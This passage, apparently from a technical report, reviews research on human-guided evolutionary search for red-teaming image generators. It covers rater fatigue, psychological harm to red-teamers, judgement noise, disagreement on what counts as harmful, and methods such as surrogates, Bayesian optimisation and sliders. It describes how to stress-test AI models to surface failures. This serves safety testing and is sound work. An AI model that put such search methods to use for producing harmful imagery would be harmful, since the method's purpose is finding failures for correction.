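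Few studies have measured how people experience a red-teaming session. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. On a questionnaire that rated each kind of workload from 1 to 10, effort averaged 8.4, mental demand 7.0 and frustration 5.75. Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short, and only one asked to stop early.

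This suggests that people can find red-teaming exhausting and still want to go on. It is weaker evidence about evolving images, because the participants had to invent their own attacks. Kim and colleagues observed that most struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. On average, each participant made about four attempts, with nearly seven exchanges per attempt, and so read fewer than 30 replies in 45 minutes. Someone judging a grid would see 300 images in a similar time and have far less to invent.

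A ceiling of 20 generations for a red-teaming search is not well supported, but there is little reason to expect one person to go far beyond that in one sitting. Fifteen generations is a sensible first plan. A team can then replace this borrowed figure with its own by inserting repeated screens into its first few sessions.

### How red-teaming can harm the people who do it

Everything so far applies equally to pictures of malformed hands and pictures of violence or abuse. But continuing to look at disturbing material can also injure the rater, even if their judgement stays good, which is a problem most design studies never had.

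*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interactional labor" for the cycle of playing a malicious user, imagining possible harms, recording what the model produces and starting again. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have made, red-teamers help create the material. Pendse and colleagues argue that this can cause moral injury, meaning guilt and shame after acting against one's own beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their interviews, where the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves.

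Knowing that the output is artificial doesn't fully protect people from stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only by text. This is a reason to expect images to be more stressful than text, and practitioners told Ren and colleagues that image and video work was the hardest.

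Kim and colleagues measured distress before and after their 45-minute task. It rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, and negative feelings rose by about as much. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, who reported shame, a pounding heart and a sense that their future might not turn out well. The study had no comparison group, so part of the increase may come from doing any demanding task for 45 minutes. The participants were also the targets of the stereotypes they elicited, which probably made the experience worse than it would be for others. Pendse and colleagues report that red-teamers felt positively about their tasks in an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic, which also measured well-being.

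Across all 67 workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, most of whom were moderators, poorer sleep correlated with weekly hours of exposure (r = 0.36) and more strongly with hours worked at a stretch (r = 0.43). These correlations don't prove that the exposure caused the poor sleep, but they suggest that splitting the same amount of work into shorter stretches is worth trying.

One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. In an evolutionary search, a hardened rater might pass over an image that would shock an ordinary user. The program would then breed towards worse images, which could harm the rater further.

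Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that a red-team operation succeeds by uncovering increasingly harmful content. Interactive evolution makes this escalation almost automatic, because each generation descends from the images that came closest to the harm. Suppose the first screen contains one disturbing image, the second two, and so on up to 15 on the fifteenth. The rater sees 120 disturbing images, 65 of them on the last five screens, when they are also most tired. Stopping after the tenth screen would reduce the total to 55. A rater who judged 300 random images, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, would most likely see no disturbing images.

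Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support, and staff relied on each other or endured the strain silently. The work often went to students, recent graduates and women, who had little authority in the organisation. At one company, men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

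### Protective measures and the evidence for them

Most proposals for protecting red-teamers come from other professions. Pendse and colleagues draw on actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and Gillespie and colleagues list measures from existing red-teaming exercises. Few of these proposals are supported by evidence from red-teaming.

| Measure | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
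| Greyscale, blurred or smaller images | Content moderation | Some studies with content workers; no separate test with red-teamers |
| Talking with colleagues | Content moderation | Linked to lower distress among moderators |
| Counselling | Content moderation | Availability linked to lower distress, but no significant link with use |
| Stepping out of the role, rituals before and after work | Acting, war photography | Proposed for red-teamers |
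| Varied assignments | Social work | Proposed for red-teamers |
| Warnings, opt-outs, breaks, mood checks, choice of topic | Red-teaming exercises | Recommended or in use, without separate tests |
| Screening, monitoring, meditation, debriefing | Kim and colleagues' study | Used together; distress still rose during the task |

The findings on colleagues and counselling come from research by Spence and colleagues, as summarised by Pendse and colleagues. They are associations, and the lack of a link between using counselling and lower distress may mean that the most distressed people are the ones who seek help. Low use is also hard to interpret, because stigma or fear for one's job can keep people away. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had visited the therapists on call. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone had access to professional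 support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it.

Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, watched the others for signs of distress and let anyone stop without losing pay. Afterwards they offered a five-minute breathing meditation and held a debriefing. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before the meditation, so the results can't show whether the meditation or the debriefing helped.

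Image filters are easy to build into a search tool, but they can hide what the red-teamer is looking for. Blurring would hide fused fingers. Greyscale keeps the shape of a hand and makes blood less vivid, but it would hide a fault in skin colour. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' interviews needed black-and-white images, while another needed unfiltered ones to understand the context. The rater should be able to switch the filter on for the whole grid and off for a single image.

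Evolutionary search may give red-teamers some distance from the material, because they choose among images instead of writing each harmful prompt. Similarly, one red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list was reassuring because someone else had thought of the prompts. But red-teamers using evolutionary search also ask the program for something worse with each click, which could have the opposite effect. Nobody has compared how choosing images and writing prompts affect red-teamers.

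The search loop needs changes for disturbing material. Keeping selected parents on the screen helps with comparison, but the rater then sees the worst images again in every generation. The tool can cover the parents and the archive thumbnails and reveal them on request. It should also suggest stopping at the first clear find, since breeding a more extreme version adds exposure and often little information.

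According to Pendse and colleagues, war photographers think of traumatic images as a kind of radiation, and they monitor and limit their dose. A red-teaming tool can track a rater's dose by counting the images they select or save, and end the session at a limit the rater chose beforehand. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring people's well-being easily turns into workplace surveillance. Recording choice times and gaze carries the same risk, so raters should control these records and managers shouldn't use them to measure performance.

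## Asking for judgements that survive noise

Even a rested rater is inconsistent, so ending a session before the rater tires doesn't make every judgement reliable. For a grid of images, a sensible default is to let the rater pick any number of candidates. Asking for the same judgement again helps mainly late in a search, when the images differ by less than the rater's own inconsistency. When raters are judging whether a picture is harmful, rather than whether a hand is malformed, some of their disagreement is information that the tool should keep.

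### Where the noise comes from

A rater who sees the same image twice may score it differently. Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, measured this fluctuation for a program that evolves portraits. One person scored 60 faces five times each, and they calculated the standard deviation of each face's five scores. The fluctuation followed a similar pattern for faces from the first, tenth and twentieth generations. If other raters behave the same way, the noise stays constant while evolution makes the images more alike, so late choices are less reliable even without fatigue.

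Scores also drift because people rate each image relative to the others on the screen. Nakano and Takagi (2009), in *Influence of Fitness Quantization Noise on the Performance of Interactive PSO*, describe a correction that copies some candidates unchanged into the next generation. If the copies' scores fall by one point on average, the program adds one point to every score in the new generation. A tool that keeps the parents on the screen already has these copies, but a correction based on a few images is itself noisy. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the average change for three parents has a standard deviation of √2/√3, or about 0.8 points. If the parents differ each time, the error grows to about 2.6 points after ten generations, on a scale that may have only five. Showing the same few reference images on every screen avoids this build-up.

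This kind of drift matters only when the program compares scores from different screens, for example to train a model that predicts the rater's choices. A rater who becomes stricter about every hand by the same amount still ranks them in the same order.

Coarse scales hide differences. Two hands can both score 4 out of 5 although one is slightly worse, and even a perfectly consistent rater would give them the same scores again. Raters also disagree with each other. Liu and Takagi (2009) report in *Relationship Between Similarity of Parallel IEC Users and Efficiency of Cooperative Parallel* that users who search together sometimes do worse than an ordinary interactive search, depending on how similar their judgements are.

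### Ways of asking

The table compares four ways of judging a screen of 20 images. The information figures are upper limits, calculated as if all answers were equally likely and free of noise.

| Way of asking | Answers per screen | Most information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 1 | 4.3 bits | One slip decides the only parent |
| Pick any number | Usually a few clicks | 20 bits | The rater's threshold for selecting an image can shift |
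| Rate each from 1 to 5 | 20 | 46 bits | Most work per image, and scores drift between screens |
| Compare pairs in a knockout tournament | 19 | 19 bits | A good image can go out early |

In theory, rating conveys the most information, but people find fine scales hard. Takagi and colleagues showed faces one at a time to 18 people, who found a five-level scale significantly easier than one with 196 levels. Another ten people preferred a two-stage method to the five-level scale. They gave each face a rough score, then adjusted the scores after the program had sorted the faces. A red-teaming tool could work similarly. The rater would click on every hand that looks closer to failing, the tool would move those hands next to each other, and the rater would then pick the worst.

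The coarse scale seemed to do little harm in simulations. Takagi and colleagues compared a continuous scale with scales of 3 to 15 levels, and the progress curves correlated at 0.99 or more over the first 20 generations. That is a weak test, because two steadily falling curves correlate strongly even if one falls half as fast. In a more direct test by Nakano and Takagi, a genetic algorithm did about as well with 5 levels as with 1,000, but particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best points found so far, did worse with fewer levels. Their table of settings lists 200 candidates per generation, but a later passage mentions 20, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a single screen of candidates.

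Comparing pairs is easier still, at least for sounds. In *A Study on Application of Fitness Inference Method to PC-IGA*, Watanabe, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi had nine people with normal hearing adjust a hearing aid while listening to simulated hearing loss. In one version, they chose the better of two sounds in a knockout tournament, and the winners' children replaced the losers. In the other, they rated 20 sounds on five levels and then compared each with its neighbour in the ranking. All nine found the tournament less burdensome per generation, and eight found it less burdensome overall.

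Comparing pairs probably saves less effort with images than with sounds, because people can scan 20 images at once. The participants also complained that similar sounds were hard to compare and that choosing between two clearly bad ones was pointless. A red-teamer would have the same complaint about pairs of faultless hands, which would make up most of the early comparisons.

*Paired Comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) uses paired comparisons without a tournament. For each candidate, the program builds one rival by adding a weighted difference between two other candidates to a third, then crossing the result with the original. The user picks the better of the two, and the winner takes the original's place in the population. A wrong answer therefore affects only that place.

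They tested this with a simulated user, 16 candidates and 100 runs per problem. The method became significantly better than three genetic algorithms after about 10 generations when each candidate had three numbers, but only after about 40 when each had five to ten. At 16 comparisons per generation, that is about 160 and 640 judgements. Even the small GAN in Bontrager and colleagues' study takes 20 numbers, so the advantage may come too late for a single session. The simulated user also always answered consistently, so they didn't test how the method handles inconsistent answers. In a latent space, adding the difference would also lengthen the vectors. With a weight of 0.5 and unrelated vectors, the intermediate vector is √1.5, or 1.22, times too long, and the program would have to rescale the rival.

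### How often a single comparison is wrong

Suppose one hand is worse than another by one standard deviation of the rater's noise. Each judgement adds its own noise, so the noise in the difference between them is √2 times as large. The rater picks the wrong hand with probability Φ(−1/√2), or 24%. A comparison with that error rate conveys only 0.2 bits, instead of the 1 bit conveyed by an error-free comparison.

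A majority of three independent comparisons is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.24² × 0.76 + 0.24³ = 0.145.

Taking the majority vote of three comparisons reduces the error from 24% to about 15% but triples the number of comparisons. The tool can skip the third comparison when the first two agree, which lowers the average to about 2.4 without changing the error rate. Averaging three scores for each hand would reduce the error to 11%, provided the scale is fine enough to record the difference.

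Errors accumulate in a knockout tournament. The best of 16 candidates has to win four matches in a row. If each match has a 24% chance of error, the best candidate wins the tournament only a third of the time.

Independent judgements are also harder to get than the calculation suggests. Someone who sees the same pair a minute later may remember their answer. If they overlooked a second thumb the first time, they may well overlook it again. Repeats should therefore come later and in a different arrangement, or go to another person.

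### Repeating judgements or seeing more images

A team limited to 60 judgements could judge 60 random images once each, judge 20 random images three times each, or run three generations of 20 images and judge each image once. The next table compares these options for the simple case from the earlier estimates, in which the failure lies along one direction and the rater picks one image per screen. It shows how far along that direction the last pick lies on average. Both this distance and the noise are measured in standard deviations of random images. The third option uses the length-preserving mutation rule at its best strength.

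| Judgement noise | 60 images, judged once | 20 images, judged three times | Three generations of 20, judged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.19 |

At low and moderate noise, judgements are best used on new generations. For a single round of selection, a larger population is better than repeating judgements until the noise is about as large as the differences between images. At a noise of 2, repeating judgements is slightly better than either adding generations or enlarging the population.

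Repetition becomes more valuable later, because noise can stop the search altogether. A mutation of strength b pulls a parent at position p back by at least pb²/2. Selecting the best-looking of 20 children moves the search forward by at most 1.87b²/σ, where σ is the noise. The two cancel at

p = 2 × 1.87/σ.

With σ = 1, the search stalls at about 3.7, which is far enough to find a failure that appears in one random image in 10,000 but short of the 4.75 needed for a one-in-a-million failure. Showing 60 images per screen instead of 20 raises the limit to 4.6, while judging each of 20 images three times raises it to 6.5. The formula assumes that the program replaces the parent every time, so these limits would be different in a tool that keeps the parent.

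A red-teamer should therefore judge each candidate only once at the start, and repeat judgements when several screens bring no improvement. Keeping the parents on the screen already repeats some judgements, since the red-teamer compares a parent that looked worse than it was with its children in the next round.

### Does evolutionary search tolerate human noise?

Takagi's reassurance about fluctuating ratings is based on three papers, including the 1996 study of faces. Takagi and colleagues measured how much one person's ratings fluctuated, then added uniform random noise of the same width to a simulated user's scores. When they compared the continuous and coarse scales again, the curves still correlated at 0.99 or more through the twentieth generation.

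The experiment mainly tested whether coarse scales do further harm once scores fluctuate. The researchers didn't calculate how much the fluctuation itself slowed the search. The noise was uniform, which leaves out drift and occasional gross mistakes, and its width came from one person. The curves were averages of ten runs, but a red-teamer gets one run at a time, and it may go worse than the average.

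Chance errors in selection do more harm when the population is small. A few wrong choices barely change the next generation when a program selects 50 parents out of 200, but when a rater selects two images out of 20, one wrong choice supplies half of the parents. A long search can recover from that, but a session of 15 generations may be too short.

A search can also tolerate noise, in that it still improves, but be too slow for a person to use. In the one-direction example, three generations bring the average to 3.2 without noise and to 2.0 with a noise of 1. A program that can run for 1,000 generations can make up for the slower progress more easily than a red-teamer can.

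### When raters disagree about safety

A written definition of a malformed hand and a few reference images should reduce drift in raters' judgements. If two raters count different numbers of fingers on a clearly visible hand, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Whether a picture demeans someone is a different kind of question. The DICES dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations gives an idea of how much people differ. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Each conversation also had a safety expert's label, which a panel of five experts had checked.

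The crowd's majority vote disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. With 104 votes per conversation, random slips should largely cancel out, so most of this gap probably reflects different standards, and more votes from the same crowd wouldn't close it.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant here because it studied generated images. In the study, 637 raters in 30 groups, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, judged 1,000 images together with their prompts. Raters scored images from 1 to 5 for how harmful they found them and how harmful others would find them. The raters' reliability was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The study deliberately used images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images is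 probably higher.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. A woman was more likely than a man to give the higher score for harm to herself, with a probability of 0.55, and the largest difference between ethnic groups was 0.57, between Black and White raters. Both figures are close to 0.5, so most of the variation is between individuals. But some smaller groups were much more cohesive. Young Black raters, for example, agreed with each other nearly 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

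Such differences can change which images count as failures. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from the other raters, then averaged each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed as safe. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters flagged. In DICES the experts were stricter, so training doesn't shift judgements in a predictable direction.

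A majority vote would suppress such finds. Suppose 30% of people sincerely consider an image demeaning. Three randomly chosen raters would produce a majority for "harmful" 22% of the time, and nine raters only 10% of the time. Extra votes help when a rater has miscounted fingers, but here they make the tool more likely to discard a failure that matters to almost a third of its users.

The wording of the question affects agreement too. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, when raters judged harm to others, the gap between women and men shrank from 0.55 to 0.52, and that between Black and White raters from 0.57 to 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports higher agreement for harm to others (0.66) than for harm to oneself (0.57). Asking about others therefore gives a shared search more consistent guidance, but it may hide the reactions of the people a picture targets. A team looking for demeaning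 images could run separate searches with different raters and keep the images found in each.

Careful safety ratings are also slow. Rastogi and colleagues' raters took an average of 37 minutes to rate about 50 images, or about 45 seconds each, though they also had to name the type of harm and could add comments. At that pace, rating a screen of 20 images would take 15 minutes. It makes more sense to guide the search with quick picks and save the detailed questions for the apparent failures it turns up.

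Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Each of their raters judged each conversation only once, so we can't tell who would have given the same answer again. The repeated screens that help to detect fatigue can also help to check this. Someone who calls a picture demeaning both times when others don't probably means it, but if their answer changes, the disagreement may just be noise.

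## Getting more search from fewer judgements

A rater who can make about 300 judgements in a session can search further if each judgement guides more of the search. A program can predict some of the judgements, show the rater only part of a larger population, or let the rater steer along a few directions at once. Other people, or a model, can also take over some of the judging. Studies report two- to tenfold savings, but mostly for simulated users, or in clicks rather than images viewed. These methods also determine which images the rater never sees, and this matters more to someone looking for failures than to a designer.

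### Predicting the rater's choices

A surrogate is a model that predicts the person's judgement, so that a program can screen many candidates and show only the promising ones. Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, built one from simple comparisons. A later patent, the University of Illinois' *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the procedure:

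1. The rater compares candidates in pairs, and the program draws an arrow from each winner to the loser.
2. For each candidate, the program counts how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of arrows, and how many beat it.
3. The program combines the two counts to rank all the candidates, including those that the rater never compared with each other.
4. A support vector machine, a standard method for learning from examples, fits a function that predicts a candidate's rank from its numbers.
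5. A separate evolutionary search, without the person, looks for candidates that the function ranks highly. The rater then compares some of these with earlier candidates.

Suppose the rater finds hand A closer to failing than hand B, and B closer than C. A beats two hands and loses to none, so it ranks above C even though the rater never saw the two together. If the rater later prefers C to A, the three answers contradict each other and form a loop. The tool can therefore measure the rater's consistency without repeating any screen. The program breaks the loop by deleting the oldest answer in it. This rule is questionable when the rater is tired, because the latest answers may be the worst.

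The patent reports that the method needs three to seven times fewer evaluations. The evidence comes from one inexperienced user working on OneMax, where the goal is to find the string of bits with the most ones. The strings had at most 32 bits, and the user's results were compared with a theoretical prediction for an ordinary genetic algorithm. OneMax suits this surrogate unusually well because each extra one adds the same amount to the score, so a linear function fits perfectly. But a linear function has no peak, so in a latent space the program would recommend ever longer vectors unless it kept their length fixed.

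The potential saving is large when the failure is simple. Suppose it lies along one direction of a long latent vector, as in the earlier estimates, and the rater scores random images for how close they come to it. The program can subtract the average score, multiply each vector by its remaining score and add up the results. Movement in the failure's direction accumulates, while the rest mostly cancels. After N scores with judgement noise σ, the sum, rescaled to normal length, lies about

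√(N / (1 + σ²))

standard deviations along that direction. With a noise of 1, 46 scores reach 4.8, just past the threshold for a one-in-a-million failure. Picking one parent per screen would take 140 images even without noise. The surrogate does better because it uses every score, but the calculation assumes that the rater can see differences among ordinary images. If nearly all the hands look faultless, most of the scores are the same and the program has little to add up.

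Real users are harder to predict. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* (2006), Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues worked with people designing micromachines, which are tiny mechanical devices. Users could promote a design, demote it or leave it neutral. The program preselected "demote" for designs that were too stiff, had too sharp an angle, had parts too close together or were too stubby. These four rules were fuzzy, meaning that a design could break them to a greater or lesser degree.

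In nine test runs by six people, the preselected answer matched the user's 77% of the time. Users made an average of 32 corrections per run, when they would otherwise have marked 62 designs themselves. The average saving per run was 51%. But Kamalian and colleagues measured effort in clicks, and users still had to look at every design to check the program's answer. The 77% match rate should also be compared with about 56%, the rate for a program that always chose "neutral", since users left about that share of the designs neutral.

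The rules matched experienced designers 85% of the time, although they had matched only 73% of the scores from the researcher whose ratings were used to tune them. Kamalian and colleagues suspect that some users trusted the preselected answer and changed it only when they strongly disagreed, which may explain some of the agreement. For users without experience, the match was 60% and the saving was 35%.

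Kamalian and colleagues also trained standard classifiers on the same researcher's 927 ratings. The classifier that did best on the users' data, a set of decision trees, matched 74% of the researcher's ratings in validation but only 68% of the users' ratings. This drop overstates the difference, because users chose "neutral" less often than the researcher did. The trees saved 22% of clicks in validation and 30% on the users' data. The comparison with the four rules was uneven because the users could see the rules' answers on the screen when they gave their ratings.

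Kamalian and colleagues couldn't find a rule that predicted "promote", which users chose only about 8% of the time. Red-teaming has the same difficulty because near misses are rare too. If 5% of images are worth selecting, a surrogate that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. A team should therefore measure how many of the person's selections the surrogate would have shown them, rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

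### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation also predicts the person's judgement, but it keeps track of how uncertain each prediction is and uses that to choose the next question. In the preferential version, the person only compares candidates, which is often easier than rating them, as *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes. The method works like this:

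1. The program assumes that each latent vector x has a hidden score f(x), such as how close its image comes to the failure. If the rater's noise has standard deviation σ, image a beats image b with probability Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / √2σ). A difference of one σ gives 76%, as in the earlier example of comparing two hands.
2. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, describes what the program believes about f. It assumes that nearby vectors have similar scores. For every vector it gives an expected score and an uncertainty, which is smaller near vectors that the rater has already judged.
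3. After each answer, the program makes the functions that agree with it more probable and the others less so.
4. A formula called the acquisition function chooses the next images to compare.
5. When the rater stops, the program returns the vector with the best expected score.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 1.0. Candidate A has an expected score of 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and candidate B has an expected score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.23 for B. The program shows B because it could score much higher than A, though it will probably score lower.

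In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) point out that a program can waste comparisons if it always picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. Two equally good images will always have a 50% chance of beating each other, so the program could keep choosing them and learn nothing. In red-teaming, any two images of faultless hands would make such a pair. González and colleagues instead measure the uncertainty in the model's estimate of that probability, which falls as the rater makes more comparisons. They also warn that expected improvement can be too greedy and stay close to the best candidate found so far. They prefer to draw one plausible function from the model at random and use its best point as one of the two candidates.

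Comparing two images at a time conveys little information, so later versions show more images at once. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) extends the model to more than two candidates. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) let the user pick any number of the images shown, with a typical limit of 50 questions. Each user had a target image and could no longer get closer to it by changing the prompt. When 30 outside volunteers judged the final images, the method did better than five others.

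That method alters the model's self-attention features during some of the denoising steps rather than searching latent vectors. These features are internal values that the model uses to relate parts of the picture to each other. Altering them is fine for someone who wants a particular picture, but users of a finished product can't do it, so a malformed hand found this way would be no evidence that a user could get one.

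Rajagopalan and colleagues searched a small set of alterations because Bayesian optimisation works poorly in many dimensions. Any two random vectors of 16,384 Gaussian numbers are about 181 apart, give or take 1, so hardly any are close together. A Gaussian process therefore makes almost the same prediction for every new random vector. It can do better with candidates bred from images the rater has already judged, because those are closer to one another.

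A surrogate could instead learn from features of the images, such as the shape of the hand, which are usually more informative than the raw latent numbers. But the program must then generate each candidate image before it can make a prediction about it. At the speed of Kumada and colleagues' diffusion model, generating 1,000 candidates would take more than an hour. Few-step samplers are faster, but with some of them, changing the starting noise barely changes the image.

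### Showing only part of the population

A program can keep a large population and have a person judge only a small part of it. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues used a population of 100 and showed nine candidates at a time to a simulated user, who picked the best. The program then scored all 100 by their similarity to that pick and bred the next generation.

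On OneMax with strings of 100 bits, 20 picks led to a string with about 70 ones, compared with 50 in a typical random string. An ordinary interactive search with a population of ten did equally well after 20 generations, but the simulated user had to evaluate 200 candidates. Quiroz and colleagues describe the difference between 200 evaluations and 20 picks as a tenfold reduction in feedback. A person making those picks would still have had to look at 180 candidates, so the saving in viewing time would be small.

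Breeding several generations between picks is a more convincing way to save judgements. With nine randomly chosen candidates per screen, running ten generations per pick raised the result after 20 picks from 66 ones to 79. The user's picks guide the search, and the program does the breeding that would otherwise need more screens.

The gain disappeared when the simulated user was very inconsistent:

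| Noise in the user's judgement | One generation per pick | Ten generations per pick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 78.7 |
| 1 | 66.2 | 76.3 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 61.5 | 61.8 |

The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of 5, so the noise in the last row is equivalent to a noise of 1 in the earlier examples, which is not extreme. The best string on a single screen of nine random strings has about 57 ones on average, so 20 picks achieved little at this noise level. This happened because the program spent ten generations at a time breeding towards a mistaken choice.

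Showing varied candidates partly protected the search from the user's mistakes. With a noise of 2 and ten generations per pick, showing the nine candidates with the highest predicted scores gave a result of 64.6, compared with 72.5 for nine random ones. Quiroz and colleagues explain that a varied screen gives the user a chance to correct an earlier mistake, while the top candidates all resemble the last pick.

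Hiding 91 of the 100 candidates is a bigger problem in red-teaming than in design, because a designer who misses one good shoe will see others, while a red-teamer may miss the only example of a failure. If only one of the 100 shows the failure, a random display of nine has a 9% chance of including it. Scoring candidates by similarity to the last pick makes this worse for a different kind of failure, which gets a low score and is bred out. A tool could run automatic detectors for known faults over the hidden images, but they would miss unfamiliar ones.

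### Steering with sliders

A slider lets the rater explore a whole range of images with one movement. In *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave each of four images its own slider. The sliders set the weight of each image's latent vector in a blended image, which appeared beside them. When the user was satisfied with the blend, Bayesian optimisation proposed three new images to combine with it. Each round therefore searched only the small part of a 512-dimensional space between four latent vectors.

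With all controls except the sliders switched off, three participants took an average of 17.2 seconds per round with one slider and 53.4 seconds with four. In a separate comparison, four people used 15 rounds with one slider and 4 rounds with four sliders. At the measured speeds, both would take about four minutes, so extra sliders don't obviously save time.

Chong and colleagues also compared their full system with iGAN, a tool in which users draw what they want. Eight people tried to recreate photographs of faces, and 50 crowd workers judged the results. The crowd workers preferred the slider system's results for all four photographs, by between 62% and 85%. This supports the idea that people can steer towards a picture they couldn't draw, but the system also had editing tools, so we can't attribute the result to the sliders alone.

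Those editing tools let users mark a region to keep, or erase one that looked wrong without explaining what was wrong, and the program then favoured new candidates that fit the edits. A red-teamer testing hands could keep the nurse and the cup while asking for changes to the fingers.

For a failure that lies along one direction, sliders could be about as fast as a grid. If the program keeps all vectors at normal length and the rater sets every slider perfectly, each new random image raises the square of the current position along that direction by an average of ½. A slider that can also push the blend away from an image doubles this to 1. With three new images per round and 53 seconds per round, reaching a one-in-a-million failure takes about 15 rounds (13 minutes) with ordinary sliders, or 8 rounds (7 minutes) with two-way ones. The grid takes about 12 minutes for seven screens of 20 images,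 at five seconds per image.

Chong and colleagues average the vectors, which makes the blend too short. A tool for red-teaming should therefore rescale it before generating the image.

The tool's save button should work while the sliders are moving. The rater may pass through dozens of images in one round, and a failure that appears briefly between two settings is as useful as one at the end. In this respect, sliders suit red-teaming better than a method that doesn't show the rater most of its candidates. But sliders can't produce a failure that lies outside the current subspace.

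### Sharing the search

Picbreeder's users could start from random images or continue from someone else's published image, which is called branching. At 15 generations per session, the skull's 74 generations would take about five sessions, but no single user had to complete them all. Artbreeder, a later website inspired by Picbreeder, applies the same idea to images from GANs.

Red-teamers could hand over a half-found failure in the same way, since an archive entry contains everything needed to reproduce the image. But Picbreeder's users continued from images they found interesting, and two slightly fused fingertips would interest only someone who knows what to look for. The entry needs a short note describing the flaw, where it is in the picture, what has made it worse and what the previous rater tried. Without a record of what was tried, several people may breed the same near miss and find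 the same failure.

The new rater should also judge the previous rater's last screen before seeing which images that rater picked. If the two choose very different images, they should go back to the written definition before continuing. Handovers have another drawback when the material is disturbing, because the new rater starts with the worst images without a gradual introduction. No published study has tested such handovers in a latent-space search for failures, so a team would have to find out how much progress is lost at each one.

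A search can also reuse surrogates trained on earlier users' ratings. A new surrogate normally needs several generations of ratings before it is useful, and by then the session may be nearly over. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, avoid this delay by using models of previous users. In each generation, the program selects the stored model whose ratings are closest to the current user's and uses it to screen 200 candidates. The user sees the best 18, along with two from the previous generation.

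Henmi and colleagues tested the method with simulated users and found that it helped when the stored models were similar to the current user. They then measured how much real people differed in three design tasks. On their scale, a distance of 0.2 equals a difference of one point on a five-point rating.

| Task | Average distance between users |
|---|---|
| Judging micromachine designs | 0.23 |
| Judging the lighting of a computer-generated figure | 0.30 |
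| Judging how cool a logo is | 0.35 |
| Judging how desirable a logo is | 0.38 |

Two people choosing among the five ratings uniformly at random would differ by about 0.4 on average. The logo ratings were therefore not much closer than random ones, and a model of one user's taste would be of little use to another user. Henmi and colleagues expect their method to help with the micromachines and the lighting, mainly in early generations.

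Judging malformed hands should be more like judging micromachines, because raters share a standard. Judging whether an image is demeaning may be more like judging logos. Even where raters agree, a model of an earlier red-teamer's judgements will favour the failures that person already knew, so it is better for starting a search than for deciding what counts as a discovery.

Another way to share the work is to have a group judge the same images. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, evolved pictures in the 100-dimensional latent space of a GAN trained on paintings. Five people rated each picture from 1 to 10, and their average rating was its fitness. After 25 generations of 15 pictures, 31 new people compared the ten best with random ones and preferred the evolved pictures 60% of the time.

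This shares influence among the raters without reducing the work each one does. Each person rated 375 pictures, more than the 300 in the session planned earlier, and the group gave 1,875 ratings in total. To save effort, a group would have to divide the pictures among its members. Averaging can also hide failures that only some raters recognise, as a majority vote does.

### Letting a model judge

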